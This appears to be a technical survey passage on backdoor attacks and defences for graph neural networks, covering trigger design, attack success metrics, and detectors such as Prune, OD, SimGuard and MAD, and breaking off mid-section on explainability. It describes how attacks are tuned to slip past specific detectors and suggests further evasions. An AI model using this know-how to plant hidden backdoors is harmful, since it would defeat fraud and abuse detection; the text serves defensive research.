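# Backdoor detection and mitigation in graph neural networks

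## How graph backdoors work and how defences divide

Graph neural networks (GNNs) are machine-learning models that take a graph as input. A graph consists of nodes, the edges between them and, usually, a list of numbers describing each node, called its features. Researchers have used GNNs to detect fraudulent Bitcoin transactions and fake social network accounts, and to study molecules for drug discovery. A backdoor is an association that an attacker plants in a model during training, linking a certain pattern (the trigger) to a class the attacker has chosen (the target class). The backdoored model handles ordinary inputs about as well as a clean one, but predicts the target class when an input contains the trigger. A fraudster can use a backdoor to make a transaction pass as legitimate by arranging the nodes and edges around it to form the trigger.

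The first backdoor attacks on GNNs date from June 2020, and defences came slowly. Yang, Li and Li (2024) call their *Graph Neural Backdoor* the first survey of the subject. It lists more than twenty attacks and only three defences.

### What a graph neural network computes

Cora, a small benchmark used throughout this literature, is a citation network of 2,708 papers in seven subject classes, with 5,429 links between papers. Each node is a paper, and its features record which words the paper contains. In *node classification*, the model predicts the class of each node, such as a paper's subject in Cora. In *graph classification*, it predicts one class for a whole graph, such as a molecule that may be toxic, or a Twitter user together with the accounts around it.

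Both tasks rest on message passing. Each node starts with its own features, and at every layer the model recomputes the node's representation from the node itself and its neighbours. In the notation of Yang and colleagues:

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(W^{(l)} \cdot \phi\left(h_v^{(l)}, \{h_u^{(l)} : u \in N(v)\}\right)\right)$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the representation of node $v$ at layer $l$, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, $\phi$ combines them (by a mean, a maximum or a learned weighting), $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of trained weights, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function. In the graph convolutional network (GCN), the most common variant, $\phi$ is a weighted sum over the node and its neighbours. Neighbour $u$ has weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_v \tilde d_u}$, where $\tilde d$ is a node's number of neighbours plus one. For node classification, a classifier takes the final $h_v$ as input. For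 graph classification, a readout function first pools all the node representations into one vector.

After $K$ layers, a node's representation depends only on the part of the graph within $K$ hops of it. The average node on Cora has four neighbours, so a plain average over the node and its neighbours has five terms. If an attacker links a new node to it, the average has six terms, and the attacker chooses the features in one of them. In a two-layer network, any other nodes attached to the new node also affect the representation. This largely explains why a trigger of three nodes can be enough.

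### The attacker's objective

To poison the training data, an attacker picks some training samples, attaches a trigger to each, and changes their labels to the target class. A clean-label attack picks only samples that already belong to the target class, so it doesn't need to relabel them. Such poisoning is plausible on a social network. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* that an attacker can link fake accounts to real users, and that many labels for malicious users come from other users' reports, which anybody can file.

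Whoever trains on this data minimises a sum of two losses. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, write it as

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{clean}}\,\ell(F_w(x), y) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y_t)\sim D_{poison}}\,\ell(F_w(x'), y_t)$$

where $F_w$ is the model with weights $w$, $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $x'$ is a sample with a trigger and $y_t$ is the target class. The first term keeps the model accurate on clean samples, which is what hides the attack. The second ties the trigger to the target class. The two hardly compete so long as the trigger is rare among clean samples, because the model can then satisfy the second term without changing its answers anywhere else.

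The weight $\lambda$ depends on who trains the model. If the victim trains normally on a dataset with a poisoned share $\gamma$, $\lambda$ is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or about 0.05 when 5% of the samples are poisoned. An attacker who trains the model and hands it over can choose $\lambda$ freely.

### Two founding attacks, and the kinds of trigger

Two attacks appeared in the same month of 2020, and each paper presented its own as the first on GNNs.

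*Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2020) uses a random subgraph as the trigger. Later papers call the attack SBA, for subgraph-based backdoor attack. It was originally used against graph classification. The attacker chooses a number of nodes $t$ and a density $\rho$, the share of node pairs joined by an edge, and generates a random pattern to match. To inject it without adding nodes, the attacker picks $t$ of the graph's nodes at random and replaces the edges among them with the pattern. By default, $t$ is 20% of the average graph size, $\rho$ is 0.8, and 5% of the training graphs are poisoned. For the Twitter data, where graphs average 63 nodes, the trigger has 13 nodes and about 62 edges.

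On the Twitter dataset, the backdoored model sent 82% of trigger-bearing test graphs to the target class, while accuracy on clean graphs fell from 0.71 to 0.69. Drawing a new random pattern for every graph instead of reusing one barely changed the success rate (81%). The team suspects that this is because the random patterns are structurally alike. If so, the model has learned to recognise something like an unusually dense patch rather than one particular pattern. Pattern generators that imitate natural networks did worse. A trigger works best when it looks like nothing in the clean data, but this also makes it easy to find, and much of the later work on attacks and defences deals with that trade-off.

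GTA, the graph trojaning attack introduced in *Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020), replaces the fixed pattern with a small neural network, the generator, that produces a different trigger for each graph, including its edges and node features. An attention network first encodes each node in a subgraph $g$ of the host graph, together with the node's surroundings. The generator then joins two trigger nodes if their encodings, after a learned transformation, have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. It computes each trigger node's features from the same encodings through another learned layer. The trigger $g_t$ replaces the part of the host graph that it most resembles, which keeps the change small.

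Xi and colleagues train the trigger and the model against each other's current state:

$$g_t^* = \arg\min_{g_t} \ell_{atk}(\theta^*(g_t), g_t) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(g_t) = \arg\min_\theta \ell_{ret}(\theta, g_t)$$

The loss $\ell_{ret}$ measures how much the backdoored model, with weights $\theta$, differs from the original model on clean graphs. The loss $\ell_{atk}$ measures the distance between trigger-bearing graphs from other classes and graphs of the target class. Both compare internal representations, because this attacker publishes a pre-trained model without knowing what classifier a user will put on top of it. Fully solving the inner problem at every step would take too much computation, so the attack alternates between small updates on the inner and outer problems.

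Tailoring the trigger helps most on large graphs. When the attacker had 1% of the data for a molecule task, GTA succeeded on 98.0% of graphs containing the trigger, compared with 89.4% for a fixed, fully connected trigger with optimised features. The gap was much wider for node classification in a Bitcoin transaction network, at 89.7% compared with 52.1%.

In later node-classification work, attackers usually leave the existing edges alone and link a few new nodes, the trigger nodes, to each poisoned node. Dai and colleagues ran both attacks this way on OGB-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers. With 80 poisoned nodes, two versions of SBA succeeded less than 0.1% of the time and GTA 37.4%. With 2,400, the SBA versions reached 75.5% and 85.9%, and GTA 94.8%. Random triggers are a weak attack at this scale, so stopping SBA alone is little evidence that a defence works. Like GTA, the newer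 attacks UGBA and DPGBA learn their triggers, but they add constraints that make the trigger nodes harder to tell from ordinary ones.

A feature trigger consists of altered values in the poisoned node's own features, with no new nodes or edges. An early example is the node attack in *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (2021), which also presents an attack on graph classification. In the node attack, an explanation tool ranks a node's features, and the attacker overwrites a chosen few with fixed trigger values. *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (2025) criticises this method for ignoring message passing and placing no realistic limits on the new values. Some triggers, such as GTA's, change both structure and features.

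Researchers disagree about how much feature triggers matter. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, consider them the lesser threat because an attacker can create fake accounts more easily than edit somebody else's profile. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) counters that most defences assume a visible disturbance in the graph's structure, which a feature trigger leaves unchanged. The argument about fake accounts seems right for social networks, but it is weaker where the attacker supplies the records and can therefore choose their features.

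### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Nearly every experiment in this field measures attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy. ASR is the share of trigger-bearing test samples that the model assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test samples that it classifies correctly. A good attack achieves a high ASR and a good defence lowers it, both without reducing clean accuracy. Neither metric means much alone, because a defence can always bring ASR to zero by making the model useless.

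ASR has a baseline above zero, sometimes a high one, because even a clean model misclassifies some graphs into the target class. In the SBA experiments, Zhang and colleagues attached triggers only to test graphs from outside the target class. On the Bitcoin data, a clean model put 40% of these graphs in the target class without triggers and 51% with them. The full attack reached 78%. About half of that 78% is therefore ordinary error, and a defence that cut ASR to 40% would have removed everything the attack added. The baseline is much lower when the data has many classes and the model is accurate.

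Papers also use "clean accuracy" differently. The SBA paper uses it for the accuracy of a model trained on clean data, and calls the same measurement on the backdoored model "backdoor accuracy". Almost all later papers use "clean accuracy" for whichever model is being tested.

### A worked example on Cora

To test RIGBD, a defence that finds poisoned nodes by dropping edges, Zhang and colleagues split the 2,708 papers in the Cora graph 80 to 20. About 2,166 papers form the training graph, and the other 542 stay unseen until the test. The attacker poisons 40 training nodes and links a three-node trigger to each.

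The attacker poisons 40 nodes, 1.8% of the original training nodes, and adds 120 trigger nodes, which brings the training graph to 2,286 nodes. Under the GTA attack, an undefended GCN trained on this graph has an attack success rate of 98.98% and a clean accuracy of 82.58%.

The 1.8% figure understates the attacker's influence on training. A node affects the training loss only if it has a label, and only 10% of nodes do in the split that Dai and colleagues describe. On Cora that is about 217 or 271 nodes, depending on whether the 10% refers to the training graph or the whole graph. If the RIGBD experiments used the same share, 40 poisoned labels would make up between an eighth and a sixth of all training labels.

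In the Cora test, 271 of the 542 unseen nodes get triggers and the other 271 stay clean. One node changes the ASR of a single run by 0.37 percentage points, so the smallest nonzero average over five runs is 0.07%. The RIGBD results for Cora include values of 0.01%, which are hard to reconcile with that protocol. Differences between defences in the second decimal place on Cora are too small to be meaningful.

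Other groups poison fewer nodes. Dai and colleagues poison 10 nodes on Cora, under half a percent of the training graph. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, which presents the PRAETORIAN defence, but they call the nodes with false labels "victim nodes" and use "poisoned nodes" for victims and trigger nodes together. With three trigger nodes for each of the 10 victims, they count 40 poisoned nodes, the same number as in the RIGBD setting, although their attack is a quarter of the size.

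### Detection and mitigation

Defences do one or both of two jobs. Detection means deciding what carries a backdoor or a trigger, and it can aim at three different things:

- a model, where the result is a verdict that it is or is not backdoored;
- a sample, meaning a poisoned node or a poisoned graph, which the defender can then drop or relabel;
- a trigger node, which the defender can cut out of the graph while keeping the node it was attached to.

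Detecting that a model has a backdoor does not remove it. A list of poisoned samples is more useful, but only to someone who has not yet trained the model or can retrain it.

Mitigation means removing the backdoor's effect from the model. The defender may retrain the model, remove the neurons that respond to the trigger, train the model to imitate a second, cleaner one (distillation), or lower its confidence in the target class on samples believed to be poisoned (unlearning). Many recent defences combine detection and mitigation. RIGBD and PRAETORIAN both find suspicious nodes first and then unlearn the target class on them, so that triggers the detector missed also become less effective.

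"Prune", a baseline from Dai and colleagues that many later papers include, can be confused with pruning as a form of mitigation. Prune belongs with detection. It removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features from the graph, in the hope that the trigger's edges are among them. Pruning as mitigation removes neurons from the model and leaves the graph unchanged.

Other papers divide defences differently. In the PRAETORIAN paper, Yang and colleagues sort earlier work into poison node detection and robust training, by which they mean methods that make a model less sensitive to any disturbance of its input, for instance by adding noise during training, without looking for a trigger. This division suits PRAETORIAN, whose defender always trains the model, but it leaves out the repair of a model that someone else has already trained. *DMGNN* (2024) also describes two types of defence and lists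 detection first, which it defines as separating backdoor samples from clean ones.

At least one method fits neither job. In the SBA paper, Zhang and colleagues tested randomised subsampling, which leaves the backdoor in the model and tries to stop the trigger from activating it. The defender makes many copies of a test graph, keeps a random subset of node pairs unchanged in each copy, deletes all edges between the other pairs, classifies the copies and takes a majority vote. If the trigger is small, most copies contain none of it, and the method comes with a proof that a trigger below a certain size cannot change the vote. On the Twitter dataset, subsampling lowered ASR by 39 percentage points and accuracy by two points when the trigger covered 20% of the average graph. When the trigger covered 30%, it lowered ASR by less than one point. The proof covered only triggers below 10%, so it applied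 to neither result.

### What the defender has in hand

A defender's options depend heavily on whether they receive a dataset or a trained model, and the founding attacks, SBA and GTA, imply both situations. SBA's attacker adds poisoned graphs to a dataset that someone else will train on, while GTA's attacker publishes a trained model.

A defender facing the first kind of attacker holds the poisoned training data. In RIGBD and PRAETORIAN, which assume this setting, the defender sees the whole training graph and trains the classifier, but does not know which nodes are poisoned or which class is the target. Such a defender has plenty of clean data (more than 98% of the original training nodes in the Cora example), but it is not marked as clean.

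A defender who receives a trained model cannot search for poisoned samples, because the attacker kept them. The defender can still inspect the model, screen its inputs, or repair its weights with the small amount of clean data that is usually available.

The common complaint that backdoor defences need unrealistic amounts of clean data applies to defences that start from a finished model. Zhang and colleagues make this complaint in proposing GraphNAD, a distillation method meant to work with about 3% of the data. They say that ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training on clean samples, needs 20% of the dataset to push ASR below 25%, and that existing distillation needs 15%. In their own measurements, taken on a protein dataset under GTA, both methods got below 25% on only one of the three architectures, the graph isomorphism network (GIN). Fine-tuning with 20% clean data left an ASR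 of 63% on a GCN and 39% on a graph attention network (GAT). Distillation with 15% left 48% on the GCN, 32% on the GAT and 23% on the GIN.

Prune, RIGBD and PRAETORIAN do not require a separate clean set. Some other mitigation methods do, and a detector can also depend on clean data when the defender cannot access the training set. For example, one of the three defences in the 2024 survey uses explanation tools to detect poisoned test graphs, and it computes its threshold from graphs that the defender already trusts.

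In that survey, Yang and colleagues label each defence with up to three functions: backdoor detection, sample filtration and backdoor mitigation. The first two both fall under detection as described above, since filtration deals with the samples a detector has picked out. They separately grade defenders as white-box, grey-box or black-box, according to how much of the model and its training they can see. This scale does not distinguish a defender who has downloaded a finished model from one who has a poisoned dataset. The first can read every weight, which is white-box access, but knows nothing about the training data. The second has full control of training but no model to inspect yet. What data the defender holds is a better guide to whether a defence is usable. The survey's table also shows that it is dated, since all three defences in it work on whole graphs and none on the nodes of a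 single large graph.

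## Finding trigger nodes by similarity and by outlier scores

The attacker chooses a trigger node's features, and the first defences for node classification rely on those features being unusual. Prune compares each node with its neighbours, while OD (outlier detection) compares each node with the whole graph. Neither needs a separate set of clean data. Researchers have since designed attacks that pass these tests, UGBA for Prune and DPGBA for OD.

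### Prune

Linked nodes in citation and social networks tend to have similar features, a tendency called homophily. Nothing in GTA's training objective makes its trigger nodes follow it, so they often look quite unlike the nodes they attach to. Dai and colleagues therefore proposed deleting edges between dissimilar nodes, using cosine similarity as the measure:

$$\text{sim}(u,v) = \frac{x_u \cdot x_v}{\|x_u\|\,\|x_v\|}$$

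Here $x_u$ and $x_v$ are the feature vectors of two linked nodes. The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, as happens when two papers have no words in common. Prune has three steps:

1. Compute the similarity of the two nodes at the ends of every edge.
2. Delete the edges with the lowest similarities, about 10% of the total.
3. Train the GNN on the remaining graph.

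The defender can apply the same cut-off again at test time, to detach triggers that the attacker adds later.

Suppose a poisoned node has features (1, 1, 0) and its trigger node has features (0, 0, 1). Their similarity is 0, so Prune cuts the edge and the trigger can no longer influence the poisoned node. If the trigger node has features (1, 0.8, 0.3) instead, the dot product is 1.8 and the vectors have lengths 1.41 and 1.32, so the similarity is 0.97 and Prune keeps the edge.

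The cut-off depends on the graph. Dai and colleagues used about 0.1 on Cora, 0.2 on Pubmed (a citation network of 19,717 biomedical papers), 0.4 on Flickr (a network of 89,250 captioned images) and 0.8 on OGB-arxiv. Even clean neighbours in OGB-arxiv are very similar, so a pair with similarity 0.7 is suspicious there but not on Cora.

Cutting the edge leaves the poisoned node with its false label. A stricter version, Prune+LD (label discarding), also discards the labels of the nodes at both ends of each deleted edge.

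On OGB-arxiv with 2,400 poisoned nodes, Prune lowered GTA's ASR from 94.8% to 1.4%, and Prune+LD lowered it to 0.04%. Both defenses did worse against SBA-Gen, a version of SBA that draws its trigger features from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of real nodes. Its ASR fell from 70.8% to 31.2% with Prune and 15.3% with Prune+LD. Elsewhere, Dai and colleagues give the undefended figure as 85.9%, for what they describe as the same settings. SBA-Gen does not match its triggers to the node it attacks, but their rough resemblance to the data in general was enough to get some of them through.

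Even without an attack, Prune lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 79.7% on Cora and from 65.5% to 62.2% on OGB-arxiv, but it did not lower accuracy on Pubmed.

### UGBA makes triggers resemble their targets

Dai and colleagues introduced UGBA in the same paper as Prune, as an attack that would survive it. A small neural network takes the features of the node under attack and produces the trigger's features and internal edges. During training, a penalty applies to every trigger edge whose similarity is below a threshold $T$:

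$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum_{v_i}\;\sum_{(v_j,v_k)\in \mathcal{E}_i} \max\left(0,\; T - \text{sim}(v_j,v_k)\right)$$

The set $\mathcal{E}_i$ contains the edges inside the trigger for node $v_i$ and the edge that links the trigger to $v_i$. Once every similarity reaches $T$, the penalty is zero, and the generator is trained only to make the attack succeed.

The attack used $T = 0.5$ on Cora, Pubmed and Flickr and $T = 0.8$ on OGB-arxiv, so $T$ was never lower than Prune's cut-off. When Dai and colleagues varied $T$ against Prune+LD, they found it had to exceed 0.2 on Pubmed and 0.8 on OGB-arxiv, which are roughly the two cut-offs. They suggest choosing $T$ from the average similarity of linked nodes, which an attacker with the graph can compute without knowing the defender's setting.

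Prune deleted a tenth of the edges in each graph but did not reduce UGBA's ASR. With 10 poisoned nodes on Cora, the ASR was 96.95% without a defence and 98.89% with Prune. On Pubmed it was 92.27% and 92.87%. Raising the similarity cut-off wouldn't help much, because UGBA's trigger edges on OGB-arxiv have similarities in the same range as clean edges. A cut-off high enough to remove the trigger edges would also remove a large share of the clean ones.

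GNNGuard has a similar weakness. It is a robust GNN designed for attacks on graph structure in general, and it predates most work on graph backdoors. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as filtering out harmful edges by node similarity and adjusting edge weights during training. In effect, this builds a softer form of pruning into the model. Like Prune, it relies on the trigger node differing from its target. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, UGBA succeeded against it 99.91% of the time on Flickr and 96.88% on OGB-arxiv.

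### OD

Cosine similarity depends only on the direction of a feature vector, not its length. Multiplying the trigger node's features, (1, 0.8, 0.3), by ten gives (10, 8, 3), which still has a similarity of 0.97 with (1, 1, 0). The attacker has a reason to scale the features up, because message passing mixes them into the poisoned node's representation, and larger values have a larger effect.

*Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang and Dai, 2024) found that UGBA does exploit this freedom. In a two-dimensional projection of Pubmed's node features, the trigger nodes of both GTA and UGBA lay far from the clean ones. The paper proposed OD to make use of this separation.

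OD uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Trained on a whole graph, an autoencoder becomes good at reconstructing common patterns and stays poor at rare ones. The one in OD is an existing outlier detector called DOMINANT, which reconstructs both the features and the edges of each node. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train DOMINANT on the poisoned graph.
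2. Compute each node's reconstruction error.
3. Set a threshold $\tau$ so that 3% of the nodes have a larger error, and delete those nodes.
4. Train the GNN on the remaining graph.
5. At test time, keep DOMINANT and $\tau$ fixed, and delete any node with an error above $\tau$, including newly attached trigger nodes.

To see why OD catches UGBA, suppose that most clean features lie between 0 and 1, and compare a trigger node with features (1, 0.8, 0.3) to one with features ten times as large, (10, 8, 3). If the autoencoder returns (1, 1, 0) for both, the squared error is 0.13 for the first and 139 for the second. OD would therefore delete the second, although Prune would treat both nodes the same.

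Zhang and Dai tested OD on Cora, Pubmed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv, averaging over three GNN architectures. The ASR of both GTA and UGBA fell to 0.00% on all four, with little change in clean accuracy. OD made almost no difference to SBA-Gen, whose trigger nodes aren't outliers, but SBA-Gen's ASR was below 50% on every dataset even without OD.

The 3% threshold is a guess about the size of the attack. Zhang and Dai poisoned 10 nodes on Cora with three trigger nodes each, so 30 of the 2,196 nodes in the training graph were trigger nodes. Deleting 3% removes about 66 nodes, of which at least 36 must be clean. If an attacker adds more than about 66 trigger nodes, some will survive even if the autoencoder ranks them all above every clean node.

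### DPGBA makes triggers look typical

Zhang and Dai designed DPGBA to pass the test they had just proposed. They call a trigger in-distribution if an outlier detector trained on the poisoned graph gives it an anomaly score below $\tau$. This property is narrower than the name implies, because a trigger can pass one detector and still differ from clean nodes in ways that detector doesn't measure.

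DPGBA trains its trigger generator against a second network, $f_d$, which learns to distinguish clean nodes from trigger nodes:

$$\min_{\theta_g}\max_{\theta_d}\; \sum_{v\in \mathcal{V}_s}\log f_d(v) + \sum_{g\in\mathcal{T}_P}\log\left(1-f_d(g)\right)$$

Here $\theta_d$ and $\theta_g$ are the weights of $f_d$ and the generator, and $\mathcal{T}_P$ is the set of triggers. As $f_d$ gets better at recognising triggers, the generator has to produce more convincing ones. The clean examples $\mathcal{V}_s$ are selected to be typical nodes, for instance those whose reconstruction error is within one standard deviation of the mean. Without this selection, the generator could imitate the outliers that real graphs already contain, and OD would delete the triggers along with them.

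This constraint alone weakened the attack, because typical-looking triggers are harder than outliers for a model to associate with the target class. To compensate, Zhang and Dai added a loss that pulls the representations of poisoned nodes towards each other and towards those of clean nodes in the target class. With both the constraint and this loss, DPGBA's ASR under OD was 93.9% on Cora, 91.8% on Pubmed and 94.8% on Flickr. The reconstruction errors of its trigger nodes on Flickr and OGB-arxiv clustered around the average for clean nodes. Other graph outlier detectors did no better than DOMINANT.

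### Prune and OD against the same attacks

Zhang and colleagues compared these defences with their own method, RIGBD, in a paper at the ICLR 2025 conference. On Cora they describe the set-up of the worked example above, with 40 poisoned nodes and a two-layer GCN. The ASR values were:

| Attack | No defence | Prune | OD | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 98.98% | 17.63% | 0.04% | 40.22% |
| UGBA | 98.76% | 98.89% | 0.03% | 43.17% |
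| DPGBA | 97.72% | 91.82% | 94.33% | 85.61% |

Prune works only on GTA, OD works on GTA and UGBA, and neither works on DPGBA. This pattern matches the history of the attacks, although other groups have measured very different values for the same combinations. GNNGuard did better against UGBA here than on the other five datasets in the same experiments, where UGBA still had an ASR of at least 94%. GNNGuard also reduced clean accuracy on Cora to about 78%, compared with about 83% for an ordinary GCN.

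The table is weaker evidence than it appears. Prune's values for GTA and UGBA, and the corresponding clean accuracies, are identical to two decimal places to those Dai and colleagues published two years earlier. Zhang and colleagues probably copied them, because the earlier experiments had a different design, with 10 poisoned nodes and results averaged over three architectures, and two different designs are very unlikely to agree so exactly.

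Much of GTA's remaining 17.63% ASR under Prune probably comes from nodes that a clean model would also put in the target class, rather than from triggers that still worked. With Prune in place, Dai and colleagues also measured 16.70% and 19.56% for the two versions of SBA on Cora. Spreading predictions evenly over Cora's seven classes would put 14% of nodes in the target class.

By the same reasoning, OD's ASR values are suspiciously low. Deleting a trigger restores the node's ordinary prediction, which is sometimes the target class, so the ASR should rarely reach zero. The values may be this low because the experiments counted an attack as failed whenever OD deleted the trigger.

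With 40 poisoned nodes there are 120 trigger nodes, but OD deletes only about 69 nodes at its original 3% threshold. For ASR to fall near zero, those 69 would have to include most of the 40 trigger nodes that link directly to a poisoned node, or the threshold would have to be higher than 3%.

All three attacks in the table add nodes, whereas a feature trigger is in the poisoned node itself. Prune could delete every edge around that node without removing the trigger. OD might detect the altered features, but it can only delete the node, which at test time is the one the model is supposed to classify.

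### SimGuard looks for triggers that resemble each other

Liu and colleagues found that trigger nodes from the same attack resemble each other, even though GTA, UGBA and DPGBA are all meant to produce a different trigger for each target. On Cora, almost all the trigger nodes from GTA and DPGBA had nearly the same features. UGBA's varied more, but they were still much more alike than clean nodes are. The trigger nodes were also uniform in structure. On Pubmed, every trigger node that linked to a target had one edge under GTA and UGBA, and three under DPGBA.

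In DPGBA's case, part of the reason may be the loss that pulls poisoned nodes' representations together. Targets have different features, and sending them all the same strong signal is an easy way to make their representations alike.

An autoencoder can also miss trigger nodes that are repeated. If the poisoned graph contains many copies of the same trigger node, the autoencoder learns to reconstruct it well, so the node gets a low error even though it would be unusual in a clean graph.

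SimGuard, the defence that Liu and colleagues built on this finding, works in four steps:

1. Group nodes by their features with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters. Treat a cluster as triggers if its nodes all have nearly the same number of edges. The second condition protects clean nodes in graphs such as OGB-arxiv, where many of them have similar features.
2. Train an autoencoder on the remaining nodes, and take the best-reconstructed ones, about 10% of all nodes, as trusted clean examples.
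3. Measure how far every node is from these examples, sort the distances, and treat all nodes above the largest gap as triggers.
4. Train a separate detector on the triggers and clean examples found so far, and use it to remove triggers at test time.

Step 3 is for attacks such as UGBA, whose triggers don't always form a tight cluster. For a node with features $x$ and trusted examples $y_1,\dots,y_m$, the distance is

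$$G(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\|x-y_i\|_1}{\|x\|_1+\|y_i\|_1}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. Unlike cosine similarity, it responds to the size of the features. If the only trusted example is (1, 1, 0), the trigger node (1, 0.8, 0.3) has a distance of 0.12 and (10, 8, 3) has a distance of 0.83.

The detector in step 4 is trained by contrastive learning, which pulls the representations of clean nodes together, does the same for trigger nodes, and pushes the two groups apart. Liu and colleagues added the detector because reclustering the whole graph for every new batch of nodes would be slow.

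On Cora, SimGuard found every trigger in the training graph and flagged no clean nodes. The remaining ASR was 5.78% against GTA and UGBA and 0.87% against DPGBA. Liu and colleagues attribute this to nodes that a clean model also assigns to the target class. That is another reason to doubt the near-zero ASRs for OD. SimGuard's results barely changed as the number of poisoned nodes rose from 10 to 160. Prune also flagged every trigger node under GTA, but its precision was only 0.86%, or about 115 clean nodes flagged for each trigger node.

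Liu and colleagues also built an attack that combines the constraints of UGBA and DPGBA, so that its triggers resemble their targets and look typical of the graph. On Cora, its ASR was 95.65% against both Prune and OD, and 0.87% against SimGuard.

On Flickr, SimGuard found all of DPGBA's triggers in training but lowered its ASR only from 87.11% to 86.08%. Liu and colleagues attribute a similar result for the combined attack to the Flickr classifier, which is so inaccurate that it puts the nodes in the target class even without a trigger. They prefer to measure how many predictions return to what they were before the attack, which was 99.78% here. If they are right, DPGBA had added only about one percentage point to the ASR, and the rest of the 87.11% came from the classifier's own errors.

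SimGuard assumes that the attacker's triggers are alike. To test how easily an attacker could break this assumption, Liu and colleagues added a penalty for similarity between triggers to the attack's loss. They tried three penalty weights on each of three datasets. In eight of the nine settings, SimGuard still reduced ASR to 5.7% or less. In the ninth, on Cora, the ASR after defence was 81.8%, but the recovery rate was 94.8%. They can't both be right, given that the other two Cora settings left an ASR of 5.7%. Either one number is a misprint or the attack beat SimGuard in that setting.

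The test also leaves out a simpler way to evade the defence, in which an attacker keeps DPGBA's features but randomly varies the edges inside each trigger. Step 1 would pass over the resulting cluster, because it accepts a cluster as triggers only if the variance in its nodes' number of edges is close to zero (below 0.001, for example). Step 3 might miss it as well, since DPGBA's features are meant to look typical. Liu and colleagues varied the number of edges between trigger and target from one experiment to the next, but do not report mixing different structures within one attack.

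SimGuard is explicitly limited to attacks that attach new nodes, based on the familiar argument about fake accounts, and was not tested on feature triggers. It also works by removing the trigger node and keeping the node it was attached to, which is impossible with a feature trigger because the two are the same node.

### MAD combines three anomaly scores

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sanitizing Backdoored Graph Neural Networks*, keep the idea of searching for outliers but apply it to more than one property. They found that the average feature values of trigger nodes on Pubmed were very different from those of normal nodes, even for DPGBA. They blame the small neural networks that generate triggers, whose layers produce less natural values than real data. Their defence, MAD (multidimensional anomaly detection), makes three checks:

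- **Features.** MAD computes the standard deviation of the values in each node's feature vector and flags the nodes with the highest.
- **Embeddings.** It trains a GCN to represent each node as a vector, measures the distance between the vectors of linked nodes, and flags the edges with the largest distances.
- **Class probabilities.** It trains a substitute for the final classifier and flags the nodes whose predictions are the most certain, since a trigger is meant to produce a confident prediction of the target class.

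The last check measures certainty by entropy, $H = -\sum_c \hat y_c \log \hat y_c$, where $\hat y_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. With natural logarithms, the prediction (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.11, and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) has 1.09. MAD flags the lowest values. Each check uses a cut-off of 3% on Cora and Pubmed and 1% on the two larger graphs. MAD then deletes the flagged nodes and edges.

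In the running example, the clean node (1, 1, 0) has a standard deviation of 0.47. The large trigger node (10, 8, 3) would stand out at 2.94. The small trigger node (1, 0.8, 0.3) has a standard deviation of only 0.29, less than the clean node's, so the feature check would miss it and MAD would need one of the other checks to find it.

Zhao and colleagues tested MAD on four datasets against GTA, UGBA, DPGBA and a clean-label attack that they call UGBA-C. ASR never exceeded 3.76%, and clean accuracy was at most 1.5 percentage points lower than without a defence. Against DPGBA on Cora, the ASR was 0.53%. Several of their values for Prune and OD are identical to those in the papers that introduced UGBA and DPGBA, so their comparison adds little independent evidence about these two defences.

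Each check alone greatly reduced DPGBA's ASR, although the embedding check left it at about 15% on OGB-arxiv. The feature check's success shows that "in-distribution" triggers can still be detected. DPGBA trained its triggers to pass one kind of detector, but a simple statistic not used in that training could pick them out.

MAD's thresholds are harder to choose than its results suggest. When Zhao and colleagues varied them against DPGBA on Cora and Flickr, ASR ranged from under 1% to over 80% depending on the entropy threshold. They recommend finding the best values for each dataset, but a defender who doesn't know which nodes carry triggers can't measure ASR to compare them. The fixed percentages avoid this problem but, like OD, require guessing the number of trigger nodes.

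MAD also relies on the trigger coming from a generator that leaves recognisable patterns. Zhao and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, but an attacker could estimate all three scores with a substitute model and penalise them during training, much as UGBA penalises low similarity. Penalising overconfident predictions would probably weaken the attack, because a less certain prediction is closer to failing. The standard deviation of a node's features looks much easier to control.

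All four attacks tested attach trigger nodes, so there is no evidence on feature triggers. Two of the checks might still detect a feature trigger, since a node can have unusual feature values or an overconfident prediction without a new node being attached. Removing the flagged node from the training graph would be useful, but at test time MAD would have the same problem as OD, because deleting the node also deletes the sample that needs a prediction.

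## Finding poisoned graphs by explaining predictions

In graph classification the poisoned sample is a whole graph, such as a molecule with a false label, and finding it is hard. Jiang and Li (2022), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability*, point out that a person can easily spot a mislabelled photograph but can't tell from a graph's nodes and edges that its label is wrong. Searching for unusual structure doesn't help much either. In the SBA paper, Zhang and colleagues looked for a dense patch in each graph containing a trigger and deleted its edges, but accuracy fell sharply and ASR stayed high. Clean graphs have dense patches too, and a random trigger can be sparser than those patches.

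Later detectors examine which parts of a graph a prediction depends on. When a graph contains a trigger, a backdoored model's prediction depends mostly on that trigger, so a tool that explains the prediction should point to it.

### What an explainer returns

GNNExplainer, the best-known of these tools, takes a trained model and one graph, and gives every node and edge a weight between 0 and 1. It finds the weights by gradient descent on

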